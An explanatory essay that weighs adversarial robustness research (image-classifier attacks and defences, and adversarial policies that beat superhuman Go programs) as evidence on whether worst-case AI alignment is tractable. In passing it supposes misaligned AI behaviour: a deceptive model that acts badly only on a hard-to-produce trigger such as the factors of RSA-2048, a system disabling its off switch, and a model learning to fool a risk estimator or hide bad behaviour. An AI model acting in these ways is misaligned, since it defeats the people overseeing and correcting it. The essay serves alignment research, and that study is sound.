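# Adversarial robustness research as evidence on whether worst-case alignment is tractable

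## What is worst-case alignment, and why does adversarial robustness bear on it?

An AI system has worst-case alignment if it never acts catastrophically on any input it could receive, however rare. Ordinary machine learning aims for the weaker goal of good average performance. Training adjusts a model to score well on a large sample of inputs, and testing measures its score on another sample from the same source, so neither reveals much about inputs missing from both samples. Adversarial robustness research tries to make neural networks work reliably on inputs chosen to make them fail. It dates from 2013 and is the longest experimental record of attempts to turn good average behaviour into reliable behaviour on every input.

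Suppose a model fails on one input in a million. If people use it 100 million times, they can expect about 100 failures. Developers who test it on 10,000 random inputs before release have a 99% chance of seeing none, and even with a million random inputs, they would still have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none. A hundred bad outputs hardly matter for a translation service, but one may be too many for a system able to do irreversible damage. The estimate of 100 failures holds only if inputs arrive by chance, whereas an attacker searches for failing inputs and can reuse any that turn up.

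The rate of failure matters when nothing is searching for failures, but when something is, it matters whether any exist at all. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* contrasts neural network training with a misaligned AI. The training algorithm does not search for dangerous models, so if half the models it might find were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be one half. A misaligned AI, however, may be looking for a harmful action that ten human reviewers will miss, and blocking only some of its options achieves very little.

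### Adversarial examples and the defence against them

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a model fail, often almost identical to one it handles correctly. In the standard case, someone alters a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier then mislabels it. Such results mean little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker may change, what they know, and what resources they may use. An attacker is stronger if they can submit any image rather than only change each pixel slightly, or if they can read the network's parameters rather than only send queries and see the answers.

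Within a threat model, researchers report robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs still classified correctly when an attacker may alter each one. For systems that aren't classifiers, they more often report the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the failure the attacker wants. Unless a mathematical proof backs it, a robust accuracy figure can only fall as attacks get better. The most informative tests therefore use adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs or retrains against the defence under test.

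The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs on which the model fails, train the model on them, and repeat. Formally, this minimises the model's error on the inputs where that error is highest. Alignment researchers took an interest in the method because it aims for a model with no bad inputs left to find, which looks much like their own goal.

### Christiano's argument

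In February 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano named worst-case performance as one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with ordinary machine learning might prove impossible. A powerful system that fails catastrophically may do lasting damage before anyone can retrain it. Good average performance on the training data is therefore not enough; the system must never fail too badly, even in unfamiliar conditions or with small probability. Christiano was writing to explain why he had hope, and he thought the difficulty would be fatal only in combination with unlucky facts about how neural networks behave. Daniel Ziegler, who later led a related experiment, said in episode 17 of the podcast AXRP (2022) that Christiano splits alignment into two jobs, overseeing a system well and avoiding catastrophic failures. Worst-case performance is part of the second job.

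One reason for hope about worst-case alignment is that it only requires eliminating what Christiano calls malign failures, in which a system applies its intelligence to something harmful. He calls a failure benign if it comes from incompetence in an unfamiliar situation. For example, a robot fails benignly if it drops plates in a strange kitchen, but malignly if it works out how to disable its off switch. Christiano admits that the distinction can be unclear. A system that guesses human preferences slightly wrong, then searches hard for the strategy that best satisfies its guess, turns a small error into optimisation against people. He proposed aiming instead for corrigible systems, roughly those that keep people able to correct them, but described the hope that this would make the distinction clearer as highly speculative.

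The plan also needs an overseer, meaning a person, model or combination of both that judges whether an output is acceptable. Christiano wanted the overseer to be significantly smarter than the model being trained. He hoped to build it by amplification, in which people work with many copies of an existing model on questions that none of them could answer alone. With such an overseer, the task is to find a model that never produces an output the overseer would judge catastrophically bad. He saw three ways to do this.

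Adversarial training is the obvious approach to worst-case alignment. An adversary is trained to find inputs that cause catastrophic failures, and those inputs are added to the model's training. But even a thorough search may miss some failures. Christiano gives the example of a model whose Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. The tenth then takes about 17 minutes, the twenty-fifth about a year and the thirty-fifth about a thousand years, so a thousandfold increase in computing power brings only ten more failures into reach. Because the real world is far more complex than any training procedure, the model will fail there in ways the search did not find. Christiano concluded that more search time is not enough and that the adversary's task must also be made easier. The numbers in the example are invented, and how quickly failures become harder to find in real networks is an empirical question.

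Verification would replace the search for bad inputs with a mathematical proof that none exist. Present methods struggle with large networks, but Christiano thought specification was the worse obstacle, since nobody can write down a formal definition of "catastrophic". One solution is to train a slow, careful model of the overseer and use it as the definition. The slow model never has to run in deployment, so verification could transfer its reliability to a faster model. Another approach treats proving safety as ruling out every possible attack. The simplest such proof checks every input individually, which makes it exponentially long. If the adversary may also use "attacks" that correspond to no real input, ruling them all out is a stronger result, yet the proof can be much shorter.

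The remaining approach, transparency, means looking inside the network to find the conditions under which it would turn harmful. The malign/benign distinction matters here because a malign failure draws on intelligence, and gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, makes a network intelligent only in the parts that training exercises. A malign failure must therefore use machinery that also runs on ordinary training data, where an inspector could find it. But understanding a model's thoughts probably requires an overseer much smarter than the model. And if developers keep training away the failures they understand, they may be left with the ones they cannot understand. Christiano advised treating even one potential catastrophe found this way as a near miss, and seriously reworking the project before continuing.

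### Knowing that the search is complete

A commenter on the post objected that even if a good enough adversary might find every failure, it seemed very hard to *know* that it had, and without a strong argument for this there is no guarantee. The commenter thought verification was little better, because checking a model on all inputs should take orders of magnitude more queries than training it did.

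Christiano's replies dealt mainly with verification. He answered that the work it takes need not explode when the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard. If almost any model has a close neighbour that satisfies the property, while the task uses nearly all of the model's capacity, then checking the property may add little work. That is a reasonable answer about the amount of work, but it does not show how anyone running an adversarial search would know when to stop. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* gives a general reason to think that fixing failures as they turn up may never bring the failure rate near zero. High-dimensional spaces have exponentially many corners, each rare problem differs in kind from the others, and patching one does not fix the rest.

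In Christiano's later version of the argument, the adversary can offer a pseudo-input, a description of a situation in which the model would misbehave, instead of constructing a concrete input. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the problem with Christiano's guidance, explains this version in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The model must behave "acceptably" at all times. Acceptability is defined so that a model that is always acceptable and does well on average should be good enough, and so that requiring it should not make a hard problem much harder. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, and so does doing nothing of interest.

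Suppose a deceptive model behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has managed to factor. The model can recognise the factors with one multiplication, but no adversary can produce them, so ordinary adversarial training would never trigger the bad behaviour. If the adversary can describe an input instead of producing it, it can at least raise this case by writing "an input containing the factors of RSA-2048".

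Hubinger also calculates the risk that remains after a clean training record. The calculation assumes that every step carries the same unknown chance of misbehaviour, independently of the others, and that all values of that chance are equally likely beforehand. After m acceptable steps in training, the probability of at least one unacceptable step in the next n is then n/(m + n + 1). After a million acceptable steps, the risk is about 1% over the next 10,000 steps and about one half over the next million. Widely used systems may run for much longer than they were tested. The assumption that all steps are alike also fails for a model that watches for signs of deployment.

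The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano went on to found, has since turned from finding failures to estimating how often they occur. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* looks for methods to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without finding an input that causes it. More recently, ARC has described a plan to train a model until the estimated frequency of catastrophe is acceptably small, which is a weaker goal than ruling catastrophe out. The plan still calls for an adversarially robust estimator, because the model trains against the estimate and could otherwise learn to fool the estimator.

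### What robustness research can test

Work on adversarial examples is relevant here in three ways. Most directly, it tests the first of Christiano's approaches. Researchers have run adversarial training against determined attackers for years, and their results are evidence about whether attackers eventually stop finding failures or keep finding new ones, as in the 2^N picture. In a debate with critics of his wider programme, Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly altered image correctly probably takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly, but that adversarial training would probably succeed with enough of both.

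Robustness research also shows whether models become reliable in the worst case as their average performance improves. If they did, worst-case alignment would need little separate effort. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI report that people working on AI safety have often assumed that more capable models will be robust. Gleave and colleagues doubt this, citing superhuman Go programs that lose to weak but specially trained opponents. They grant that capability often improves robustness, and that systems that are both general and human-level might be robust even though systems with only one of those qualities are not.

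Finally, adversarial robustness matters for the tools of alignment themselves. Most proposals use helper models to train or check the main one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, a reward model learns from people's judgements to predict which outputs they will approve, and the main model is then trained to score highly with it. If the reward model overrates certain outputs, training pushes the main model towards them. This optimisation is an attack on the reward model, even if nobody intends one. Gleave and colleagues rate the risk of exploitation as high for learned reward models and for schemes in which AI helps people to supervise AI. They rate it lower for imitation of human examples, where fooling the helper isn't rewarded, though imitation is limited to around human ability. Tools that only audit a finished model are also safer, provided that developers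 do not keep adjusting the training until the model passes.

A critic replied online that RLHF works quite well even with weak reward models. People keep supplying new judgements during training, so the reward model only has to be right about the outputs the current model tends to produce. When the main model finds a flaw, human raters see the result and correct it. On this view, poor robustness just means that training needs more human data, and larger models have so far needed less. One of the FAR.AI authors accepted part of this but expected flaws to multiply faster than people could label them, especially once models must learn skills that no human example demonstrates. He also feared that a model rewarded even briefly for bad behaviour might learn to hide it better.

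The critic's case is strong where no single error does much harm, which the critic explicitly assumed. Continual correction addresses average performance and takes time to work. Worst-case alignment concerns situations where one failure is irrecoverable, so correction would come too late.

The FAR.AI essay counts robustness as solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause catastrophe, a low bar that allows many smaller errors. Its rough odds, which are personal judgements from 2023, are 20% that robustness is solved before AI transforms society, 45% that it is solved afterwards and 35% that it never is.

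### Reasons to discount the evidence

Most adversarial examples are benign failures, in that a classifier that mislabels an altered photograph is not pursuing a goal. Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* describes research that traces such errors, at least in part, to patterns in the data that do predict the right label but that people cannot see. Shah adds that robustness against every kind of mistake is too much to ask, since humans do not have it either. Safety requires a system that is always *trying* to do what people want, and a model could meet that standard while misreading many pictures.

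Avoiding catastrophe may also be much easier than classifying correctly. An image classifier has to trace an intricate boundary between thousands of categories, and it can err on any picture near that boundary. Christiano hopes that a system can avoid catastrophe by staying very far from catastrophic actions and refusing whenever it is in doubt. This requires that such a wide margin not make the system much less useful, and that training can distinguish models that keep the margin from models that do not. One critic thought this approach fails for ambitious uses. If an AI is to help with something on the scale of preventing nuclear war, the critic argued, avoiding catastrophe is part of all its reasoning and cannot be treated as a separate, simple requirement.

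Christiano's scheme also gives the defenders an overseer that is smarter than the model and can ideally see its internals. He expected adversarial training to work much better with such an overseer. Experiments on adversarial examples have seldom had anything similar, so their failures may be weak evidence about a defence that does.

In one respect, though, adversarial robustness research may make worst-case alignment look more tractable than it is. Attackers can usually find an image classifier's weak spots by following its gradients. A deceptive model of the kind Hubinger describes would misbehave only on a signal that is easy for it to detect and hard for anyone else to produce. Ordinary classifiers are not built to hide flaws, so attacks on them do not test whether a search could find that kind of failure.

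## Why are image classifiers easy to fool, and does training against attacks fix them?

Research on adversarial examples in neural networks began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest pixel change that would make an image classifier give a chosen wrong label. They succeeded on every image they tried, for every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. They also got AlexNet, then a leading classifier, to label a random selection of photographs as ostriches.

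Random noise does far less harm than changes chosen by the search. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, and about half were still classified correctly. The search found changes about one-sixteenth as large that brought accuracy to zero. The team suggested that failing inputs are so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet so widely scattered that one lies close to nearly every test image.

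The same altered images often fool other networks too. The team trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit images. Images altered just enough to fool the first network every time gave the second an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the team made the changes about two-thirds larger, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. The transfer is partial, but it shows that these failures are not specific to one training run. It also means an attacker can develop altered images on their own network and then use them against someone else's.

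Image classifiers may be easy to fool partly because many small changes to an image can add up to a large change in the classifier's score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are easy to fool mainly because they behave too much like linear functions, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs, enough for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker may change each input by 8/255, or about 3% of its range. If they raise every input with a positive weight and lower all the others, the changes add up, and the score moves by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If they raise or lower each input at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by only √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017.

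The worst case is about 55 times the typical case. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with image size. Real networks show a similar trend. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) examines one dataset in which the average squared change needed to fool a classifier fell about fifteenfold as resolution rose from 64 to 400.

### Training on the worst case

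The standard form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L measures how wrong the network is on an image x with correct label y. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker alter the image first:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

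Here δ is the change to the image, and the threat model defines which changes are allowed. In the main experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attacker can read the network's weights and change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. If the maximum loss were close to zero on every image, no allowed attack could succeed.

Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so the team approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random allowed change and calculates which way to move each pixel to increase the loss. It moves every pixel a small step that way, pulls back any that have left the allowed range, and repeats. During training, the team ran seven of these steps on each image, then adjusted the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image.

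Seven steps could easily miss the worst image. To check, the team restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. These runs reached many local maxima, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that a network that resists PGD would resist any gradient-based attack. They acknowledged that a much worse input could exist in isolation, where gradients would not lead to it. A hidden trigger such as the factors of RSA-2048 would be an input of this kind.

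Robustness also depended on network size. A robust network has to classify every input within the allowed distance of each image correctly, which takes a more complicated boundary between classes. Small networks that could learn MNIST with ordinary training assigned every image to one class when trained against PGD. Larger networks did better, which fits Christiano's guess that worst-case accuracy takes a bigger network.

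On MNIST, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, the best network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack. The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, but only 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. An undefended network typically scores about zero under such attacks, so adversarial training helped. But the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images, and the training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about eight points. Mądry and colleagues concluded that robust networks might be within reach.

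### Why defences need adaptive attacks

Many researchers have looked for defences that take less compute. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed one that needs no adversarial training. The network receives noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and makes a prediction at several of its internal layers. It combines these predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one layer. The paper reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network also seemed to recognise objects by features that people use, because when an attack changed a blank image so that the network classified it as a cat, the result had features of a cat.

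Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the defence from its public code. Under AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, it kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They suspected that the defence made its weak points harder for gradient-based attacks to find without removing them. To test this, they altered the network so that every image was certain to have a slightly changed version that the network would misclassify. The original evaluation found only 60% of these planted failures.

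They then adapted the attack to the defence. PGD with 500 steps reduced accuracy to 54.0%. Next they made adversarial images against a version that used a plain average instead of CrossMax and tested those images on the real defence, which reduced accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over the network's random noise lowered it to 27.5%, and further tuning lowered it to 11.3%. None of these techniques was new. The figures come from only 100 test images, but the fall is far too large to be due to chance.

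The first version of the attackers' report had a bug that let the changes grow to ten times the permitted size. Fort found it, and the figures above are corrected. Zhang and colleagues write that experimental defences like this one, other than those based on adversarial training, have all eventually been broken. The lesson for worst-case alignment is that a defence can pass a standard test, and even look human-like on inspection, while most of its failures remain.

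### Patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many adversarial examples exploit something the network has learned correctly, rather than gaps that better learning might close. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, where x is an image and y is its label, meaning the feature tends to agree with the label. It is *robustly* useful if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A useful but non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but a small change to an image can make it indicate the wrong label.

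Their first experiment tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. For each CIFAR-10 image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network's internal representations of the two nearly matched. They gave the adjusted image the label of the image it was made to match. They then trained a new network on the adjusted images without attacks. As a control, they built a second dataset the same way, but used an ordinary network instead of the adversarially trained one to adjust the images. The robust accuracies below are for changes of total (Euclidean) size 0.25, a different threat model from the per-pixel limit above.

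| Training | Accuracy on unaltered test images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Images built from the robust network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Images built from the ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% |

Changing only the data was thus enough for ordinary training to produce a partly robust network. But building that data required a network that was already robust, so this isn't a shortcut to robustness.

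In the second, more surprising experiment, the team picked a new class at random for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabelled, such as an obvious dog marked "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing would give 10%. The same procedure gave 87.9% on a version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, reduced to nine broad classes.

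In a harder version, every class was shifted to the next one, so what people see in the picture consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new networks still scored 43.7% and 64.4%. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that identify the classes in normal photographs. This also explains transfer, since separately trained networks can learn the same patterns.

Other researchers replied that this explanation is incomplete. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful, so at least some look like plain bugs. Gabriel Goh showed that a little of the accuracy in the random-label experiment could come from robust features leaking into the alterations. Such leakage doesn't explain the shifted-label result, where robust features would lead to the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues accept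 that adversarial examples can have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also distinguishes adversarial "bugs" from attacks that work through non-robust features.

To the extent that Ilyas and colleagues are right, higher average accuracy gives no reason to expect robustness. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the labels, and the labels don't show which patterns people would accept as reasons. Developers have to supply that information separately. Adversarial training does this crudely, by training the network not to rely on anything a small change can reverse. These failures are benign in Christiano's sense, but a reward model could similarly learn patterns that predict human approval but that people can't see, and it would then reward the main model for producing them.

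### Whether a robust classifier exists and training can find it

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why every known classifier is vulnerable. The most pessimistic is that no robust classifier exists, in which case no training method could help. Proofs of this exist for some mathematical models of images, but those models probably do not fit real images, because people classify real images robustly with few errors.

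Another possibility is that finding a robust classifier takes too much data. For some simple tasks, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the data requirement is usually manageable. If a robust classifier exists, the number of examples needed to find it grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. Their result doesn't limit computing time, which may be exponential.

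Computing time could also be an obstacle to robustness. Bubeck and colleagues construct a task that is easy to learn if robustness is not required. A robust classifier for the task exists, and a modest amount of data is enough to identify it. But they prove that a broad class of algorithms that learn from averages over the data, including the gradient descent used to train neural networks, would need exponentially many steps to find it. If worst-case alignment were like this, a safe model would exist but no practical training could reach it. The task is artificial, however, and the proof does not show that natural images are like it.

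The last explanation is that nobody has found the right algorithm yet, in which case more research could solve the problem. None of the evidence rules this out. The partial success of adversarial training is mildly encouraging, but we would also expect it if partial robustness were easy to achieve and full robustness were intractable.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a geometric account of what a solution would have to achieve. They study all the inputs that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. They sample these inputs by adjusting random noise until the network is confident, then estimate in how many independent directions the samples vary. Natural CIFAR-10 photographs of one class vary in about 10 directions, while the inputs that an ordinary network confidently assigns to the class vary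 in about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Because volume grows exponentially with dimension, the network confidently classifies as "cat" a vast number of images that no person would, and almost any picture is close to one of them.

Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional classes, but even the most robust networks' classes averaged about 250 dimensions. Random samples from a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional classes began to look like recognisable dogs, horses and deer instead of noise.

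This evidence does not settle whether high dimension causes fragility. If a network is fragile, a tiny adjustment will make it confidently label any noise "cat", so the samples will remain as varied as the noise they came from. The measured dimension may be partly another measure of fragility. If the account is correct, though, patching individual failures will not be enough, and training would have to shrink the whole region of images that the network assigns to each class. Adversarial training already does some of this, though nobody designed it to. Salvatore and colleagues warn that getting an AI system to behave well over all possible images and text may be harder still.

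### What scale has achieved

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether enough computing power would finish the job on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images, and fitted the results to a formula:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

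N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, while E is the loss that remains at any scale. With images of perfect quality, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human level would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

The team used the formula to choose the network and dataset sizes, and set a record of 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with the same 8/255 per-pixel limit that Mądry and colleagues used. Accuracy on unaltered images was 93.68%. Training took over 10^21 operations, so human-level robustness would need up to a billion times more. An extrapolation that long is rough, and better algorithms could change it, but it suggests that present methods improve far too slowly to reach human level through scale alone.

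The predicted 90% ceiling is less discouraging than it sounds, because much of it seems to come from a threat model that lets the attacker change an image's correct label. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 altered images that fooled their best network. Their average accuracy was 90.46%, assuming that people would get all the other images right. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or had drawn a convincing picture of something else. Without these, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The human figures are not worst-case results, because the attacks targeted the network. The gap between the network and people on valid images is better evidence than the ceiling that robustness is hard to achieve.

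That record still ranked first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the rankings in June 2026. On ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 62.12% robust accuracy for a network that classifies 78.80% of unaltered images correctly. It also finds that adversarial training still substantially reduces ordinary accuracy, even when comparing networks of the same design. More than a decade after the discovery of adversarial examples, an attacker limited to slight changes can still defeat the top-ranked CIFAR-10 classifier on about a quarter of images.

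*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging trend. Across 36 vision models, the attack success rate fell by about 3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in model size. But this rate is an average over random perturbations, geometric masks, added objects, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. The attacker cannot see inside the model, so it cannot use gradients to find the most damaging change. The trend therefore shows that bigger models handle unusual images better, but it does not show that their worst failures are disappearing.

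The same team also trained three networks on images covered with geometric masks. The networks learned to handle masks of new shapes, but the improvement did not carry over to masks in new colours.

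## Does adversarial training work for superhuman Go programs and a narrow text filter?

Robustness may be unusually hard to achieve in image classification, because the attacker can adjust thousands of numbers at once and the networks are less reliable than people even without an attack. Two other lines of research studied settings that favour the defender more. One used Go programs, which play far better than any human and face attackers who can only make legal moves. The other used a text filter that had to catch only one kind of harm, which people can easily recognise.

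### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when these experiments began, combines a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

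KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its training was adversarial from the start. Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested whether KataGo could be exploited in practice. They used an adversarial policy, a game-playing agent trained to beat one particular opponent rather than to play well in general.

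The attacker can submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but cannot see its weights. It plays many games against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim, and learns only from its own moves, since learning from the victim's moves would teach it to play like the victim. When it searches ahead, it uses the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. Training starts against early versions of KataGo that don't search and moves to stronger ones as the attacker begins to win.

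The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The team then added a hard-coded rule against early passing, and this attacker lost all 1,000 of its games. They trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness.

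The second attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't drop until one move before the capture. A human player could easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside it first.

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker loses to amateurs, and training it took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

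This weakness, called the cyclic vulnerability, also affects other superhuman Go programs. Without further training, the same attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but notable for a player that amateurs can beat. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost always be enough for a human professional to win. Other players have since used the method against several more programs.

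### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded to the cyclic attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions based on it. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new version, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

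Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. They wanted a program that makes no game-losing blunder an ordinary human player would avoid, and that nobody can beat using little compute, even if its play is imperfect.

Wu's defence trains KataGo on hand-made positions. A new attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits with a "gift" attack that does not involve rings. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. But Go forbids any move that repeats an earlier board position, so KataGo cannot recapture, and a dead group of the attacker's comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input marking the moves this rule forbids.

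In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and a recent cyclic attack to the training. By May, the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of games against the May version at 65,536 visits, about a thousand times the search that version needs to be superhuman.

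The second defence, iterated adversarial training, is closer to the method of Mądry and colleagues. In each of nine rounds, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved defender. With a moderate amount of search, the final defender almost always beat every attacker it had trained against. But the ninth attacker, which it had not trained against, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

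The team also trained a fresh attacker that had never played the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of games at 512 visits and used less than 5% as much training compute as the defender. That percentage is misleadingly low because most of the defender's total is KataGo's original training. The nine rounds of adversarial training added about 6,600 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), and the fresh attacker used 1,401, or about a fifth of that.

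The final defender was also somewhat weaker in normal play. It lost 66% of its games against the undefended version of KataGo when both used 4,096 visits, though both were clearly superhuman.

The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might make it misjudge large rings. The team trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. They estimated that it was superhuman at 65,536 visits, but a retrained cyclic attacker still won 78% of games at that setting.

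| Defence | Attacker | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
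| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high because it includes the training of the original attacker, which the new one started from, and because the transformer's training was short. The extra training against the transformer took 409 GPU-days, while training the transformer took 563.

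As the transformer trained and became stronger, it became more vulnerable to the original cyclic attacker. This is evidence against the idea that robustness comes with skill, but not strong evidence, because the attacker had learned to beat strong programs. Wang and colleagues found that such attacks often fail against weaker versions with different flaws.

### Why the defences failed and what they achieved

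Learning to stop a known attack takes relatively little computing power. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. But the defences generalised poorly. Successive attackers varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. People find these differences unimportant, and anyone who knows how to beat one version could almost certainly beat them all. The defended programs seem to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule for when a ring is in danger.

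Tseng and colleagues also suspect that self-play provides too little variety. A program that plays only itself may never explore strategies that neither side tends to use, so it can keep a bad rule for judging rings without losing games because of it. They reached this explanation mainly by ruling out the convolutional design, and did not test other ways of training a Go program. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or finding attacks faster so the defender can train on many more of them.

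A later experiment complicates the self-play explanation. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. They played 720 games with each network against the original cyclic attacker, starting from positions that already contained a ring. The purely convolutional network lost 70.44% of its games, although it had never trained by self-play. Lack of variety in the training data could still be the cause, since human games may contain too few dangerous rings for a network to learn the right rule.

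The other network, which mixed convolutional and transformer layers, lost only 23.91% of its games. This suggests design matters somewhat. But Ju and colleagues did not retrain the attacker against this network, and KataGo's defences had also worked well against attackers that could not adapt.

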